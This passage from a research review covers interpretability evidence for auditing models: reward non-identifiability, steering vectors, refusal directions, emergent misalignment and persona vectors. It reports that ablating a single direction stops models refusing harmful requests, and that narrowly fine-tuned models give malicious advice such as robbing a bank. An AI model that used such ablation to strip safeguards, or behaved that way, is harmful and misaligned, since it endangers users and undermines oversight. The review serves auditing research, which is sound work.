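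A fair comparison would train both probes on the same layer of the same model, with equal numbers of examples, and test them on texts that differ equally from the training texts. Researchers could measure that difference by how easily a separate classifier tells the training and test texts apart. The labels would also need similar error rates. In Luikham's study, a human rater and the automatic judge agreed on 85 percent of responses about fabrication and 82 percent about omission, whereas people would seldom disagree about whether a banana is present. Mislabelling about 15 percent of the banana examples would bring the error rates closer. If the banana probe then fell as far as the deception probe, varied data and bad labels would be enough to explain the failures. If it stayed at 0.9 while the deception probe dropped to 0.6, abstraction would be a much more plausible cause.

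## Evidence on goals, refusal and character traits

An auditor who catches a model lying will also want to know what it was trying to achieve. The standard formal description of a goal is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every step an agent can take. The agent's goal is to maximise the total. But many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly.

### Many goals for one behaviour

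Suppose an agent moves from A to B and can then go to C or D. Only the step from B to C gives a reward, so the agent goes to C. Now suppose each place has a number called its *potential*, which is 5 for B and 0 for the others. The new reward for each step is the original reward plus the potential of the place it leads to, minus the potential of the place it leaves.

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
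|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |
| B to D | 0 | −5 |

The route through C still totals 1 and the route through D still totals 0, so the agent behaves as before. But someone who read the new rewards would probably describe an agent that likes B and dislikes leaving it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of change, called *potential-based shaping*, never alters which behaviour is best. Apart from rescaling all the rewards, it is the only kind of change that preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

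The problem gets much worse if the agent may be bad at pursuing its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes the agent's mistakes and biases. Given the right planner, every reward function fits every behaviour. A model that lies to a customer might be skilfully pursuing a reward for lying, or pursuing a reward for honesty with a planner that always picks the worst action. It might also have no goal, and a planner that produces lies whatever the reward.

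Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the strange accounts by preferring simpler ones. We can turn any account into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, which barely lengthens the description. The simplest accounts also include empty ones, such as the planner that ignores the reward. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. But it gives good reason to think that inferring a goal requires assumptions about how rational the agent is, and that no amount of behaviour can supply them.

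*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity between candidate reward functions is harmless if they all give the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who only wants to predict whether the agent will go to C can use either column of the table.

Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can assign different values to the same action when the environment changes. For example, suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 3 for X and −1 for Y, so an agent that maximises its average total behaves the same way under either. If the action later leads to Y every time, it is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that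 a reward function that fits the old behaviour can assign any average value to actions whose consequences have changed. Auditors face a similar problem when they test a model in one setting but are concerned about its behaviour in another.

This sets goals apart from features of the input, because a researcher can check a "Tor" latent against the text but can't check an agent's goal against anything outside the agent. None of this comes from goals being abstract in meaning, since reaching C is about as concrete as a goal can be.

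### What the inside of a network adds

These results assume that the researcher sees only behaviour. Access to the activations should help. If a network scored each possible action and took the one with the highest score, a researcher could read the scores, change them, and confirm that the choice changed too. This would rule out the planner that ignores the reward. It wouldn't rule out the opposite reward, because reversing the sign of a direction and of the weights that read it turns a network that picks the highest score into one that picks the lowest, without changing its behaviour. A language model may also have no separate reward function.

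Steering is also ambiguous, because different vectors can have approximately the same effect on a model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that adding a small multiple α of a vector v to the activations changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how strongly each score depends on each activation. Any vector that J maps to zero can be added to v without changing αJv. For example, with one score and three activations, let J = (1, 1, 0). Then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 5) both raise the score by 1, although they are at right angles.

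Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on five traits, first with a trait vector and then with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it. On average, the two sets of outputs differed by 0.12 times their spread for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the outputs never differed by more than 0.27 times their spread.

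The theoretical point is sound, but the experiments support it less than they appear to. The random vectors had length one, so if v was much longer, adding one to it barely changed it. Two vectors can also produce similar outputs because neither has much effect. This explanation is quite plausible, since one pair had almost the same effect despite a similarity of −0.54.

The traits allow a rough comparison by abstractness. Adding a random vector made an average difference of 0.12 for formality and politeness, which are largely matters of wording, and 0.13 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which are more abstract. This comparison shows no sign that directions for more abstract traits are less unique.

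### One refusal direction or many

Refusal is a good test case because it is easy to recognise in the output, while the requests that trigger it can look almost entirely different. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, using the layer and token position that worked best. Removing the resulting direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the benefits of yoga.

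This established that one direction was enough to control refusal, but not that it was the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by optimisation. They started from random vectors and adjusted them until adding them caused refusal, removing them prevented it, and removing them left answers to harmless requests intact. They then looked for whole *cones* of such directions. A cone consists of every mixture

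λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

of N directions at right angles to one another. In every model tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions affected refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family appeared to support more dimensions.

If a five-dimensional cone of directions controls refusal, two researchers could report two of its edges, with a cosine similarity of 0. Or one could report an edge and the other an equal mixture of all five edges, with a similarity of 0.45. In either case, both directions would control refusal, but they would count as different features under the usual threshold of 0.7.

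Many directions that control refusal might still act through a single mechanism later in the network. Wollschläger and colleagues found signs of this when removing one direction from the activations also weakened another, orthogonal direction in later layers. They therefore added the requirement that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions still met it, and in one small model, removing more of them at once suppressed refusal further. This suggests that refusal has several partly separate mechanisms. However, the optimisation used example responses generated using the original direction, and it searched for any direction that controls refusal when manipulated, which need not be one that the model normally uses.

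In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) varied the reason for refusing. They built 11 sets of prompts that a model might refuse because they were harmful, too vague, beyond its abilities or based on the idea that it has a body. The 11 refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and those for harmful requests were closer to each other than to the rest.

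Steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything, but the wording of the refusals differed. A direction from prompts about bodies led the model to stress that it isn't human, and one from incomplete requests produced terse statements of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoder latents, some of which are active for many kinds of refusal and others for only one or two. This explanation fits the similarities between the directions. If each direction is the sum of a common part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. They would count as different by the usual standard, even though they share the part that pushes the model towards refusal.

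The agreement in behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the reported strengths Gemma also refused at least 93 percent of harmless prompts, which left little room for the directions to differ in their effects. Qwen 7B was an exception to the agreement, as the direction from incomplete requests did not change its refusal rate at the strength used for the main comparison.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues report that removing the direction for harmful requests suppressed refusals on safety grounds but left many of the others. In another of their tests, removing most single directions had much weaker effects. In both tests, removing a direction built from all 11 sets of prompts eliminated far more refusals than removing a typical single one. One direction is therefore often enough to switch refusal on, but not to describe it completely.

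### Narrow training, broad malice

Researchers can test explanations of a model's bad character more cleanly when they know how the model acquired it. In *emergent misalignment*, a model that receives further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in GPT-4o with insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

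Their team at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They recorded each latent's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the training that caused misalignment, and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. They steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Turning these ten up made the original model misbehave, and turning them down made the misaligned models behave better.

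The most effective latent responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the usual test questions still revealed no misalignment at that level.

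Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training activate the same latent, which is abstract by any reasonable standard. This is one of the more encouraging results in the field for auditors, but it provides little evidence about whether training a second autoencoder would produce the same latent. The researchers applied the same dictionary to every model, so the latent had the same direction each time by construction.

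Latents other than the toxic persona could also lead to misalignment. Several of the ten latents concerned sarcasm, and others had labels such as "understatement" and "first person narrative". Their directions were more similar than those of random latents, but they weren't duplicates. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations, while one for sarcasm and satire led to more factual errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied 8 models and 13 sets of training data and found that models with about the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Two auditors who describe one model as "toxic" and another as "sarcastic" may therefore both be right.

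Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model immediately before and after a short period of training. Anyone looking for an objective that a developer or attacker has deliberately hidden may have none of these advantages. Part of the method does work without the test questions, since ranking latents by their activity on the training examples still placed the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents among the top 100. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a researcher who didn't know what behaviour to look for could tell which of the 100 mattered.

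### Does one direction cover every case?

A simpler method uses no dictionary. Like the refusal studies, it takes the difference between the averages for a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that this gave nearly the same direction for models trained on different bad data, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. The table gives the average similarity over all layers.

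| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most informative because the content was the same and only the format changed. A direction for general misalignment shouldn't depend on whether bad advice appears in a sentence or a Python function, so the extracted directions must also contain something about format. Deception probes have the same problem.

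Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Before any removal, 4.5 percent of its answers were both coherent and misaligned. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent. The increase is hard to explain, because two directions with a similarity of −0.04 should be nearly unrelated. Part of it could come from answers becoming more coherent, since the measure excludes incoherent ones. Either way, using one model's direction to repair the other would be unsafe.

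Li and colleagues reject the idea that these models have simply switched to an evil persona. They found that misaligned models gave worse answers to questions whose activations were closer to those of their training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. The correlation somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model, though many other layers showed the same trend. The finding also conflicts with the toxic persona result less than it first appears, because a persona latent's activity could itself depend on how closely a question resembles the training data.

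Other parts of the models may be more alike than their directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each given different bad training, and ranked their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions, and their activations could partly replace one another.

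All of these comparisons involve versions of one original model. Further training changes the weights only slightly, so each version keeps the original's features and coordinates. If the original happened to represent villains along one direction, every version would tend to reuse that direction, even if a network trained from a different seed would represent villains along three directions. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the initial evidence for a common direction came from within a single architecture.

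Researchers can at least compare written descriptions of features across model families. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran an analysis like OpenAI's on four open-weight models. The features that became more active concerned jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features raised the misalignment of well-behaved models to as much as 62 percent, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Sarcasm and disreputable characters turned up in both studies, which is fairly good evidence of stability because the models and dictionaries were different. However, Vetter and colleagues knew of the earlier result, so the test wasn't blind, and "sarcasm" is a broad label.

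### How repeatable is a character trait?

*Persona vectors*, introduced by researchers at Anthropic in 2025, are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy. To find one, a researcher prompts the model to show the trait and then its opposite, keeps the coherent answers that follow the prompt, and takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Steering with the vector makes the model show the trait without being prompted to. Since the method needs no dictionary of features, the main question is how much the vector depends on the prompts.

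*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) provides the best evidence on character traits, covering 388 of them. It derives a direction for each trait from a pair of characters, one rated high on the trait and the other low, then repeats this with other pairs. The median correlation was 0.595 between directions derived from different pairs for the same trait, compared with 0.003 between directions for different traits.

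A correlation of 0.595 would fail the usual threshold, but most of the disagreement seems to come from using only one pair of characters at a time. When the study compared one pair's direction with the average of four others, the median correlation rose to 0.747. If the pairs differ from one another only by independent noise, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between two averages of five pairs each:

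5r / (1 + 4r) = 5 × 0.595 / (1 + 4 × 0.595) = 0.88.

Two researchers who each averaged over five pairs of characters should get nearly the same direction for a trait. Averaging wouldn't produce this agreement if the network had no consistent direction for the trait. Some of the agreement might come from something all the pairs share, such as the way the prompts ask a model to play a character, but anything shared across every trait would also have made the directions for different traits correlate.

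Who writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) used several language models to write prompts for the same target model, Llama 3 8B, and the resulting vectors remained effective even when a small model wrote the prompts. This result doesn't show whether the vectors had similar directions.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits through the training of OLMo-3 7B. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22 percent of the training. These earliest vectors steered the finished chat model towards the corresponding trait, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. The direction changed less and less as training went on. Different ways of eliciting a trait all gave working vectors, but the vectors brought out different sides of the trait.

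The order in which the traits appeared doesn't suggest that abstract ones are harder to identify. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely begun to have an effect by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to how common each trait is in the training text and how simple it is to express. The vector for impoliteness, the trait closest to surface style, lost much of its steering effect after the first stage of chat training, but the vectors for evil and sycophancy did not.

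Broadly the same pattern appeared in Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data and vocabulary, so early and usable persona vectors are less likely to be peculiar to OLMo-3. This does not show whether two models of the same design, trained from different seeds, would separate evil from rudeness or sarcasm in the same way.
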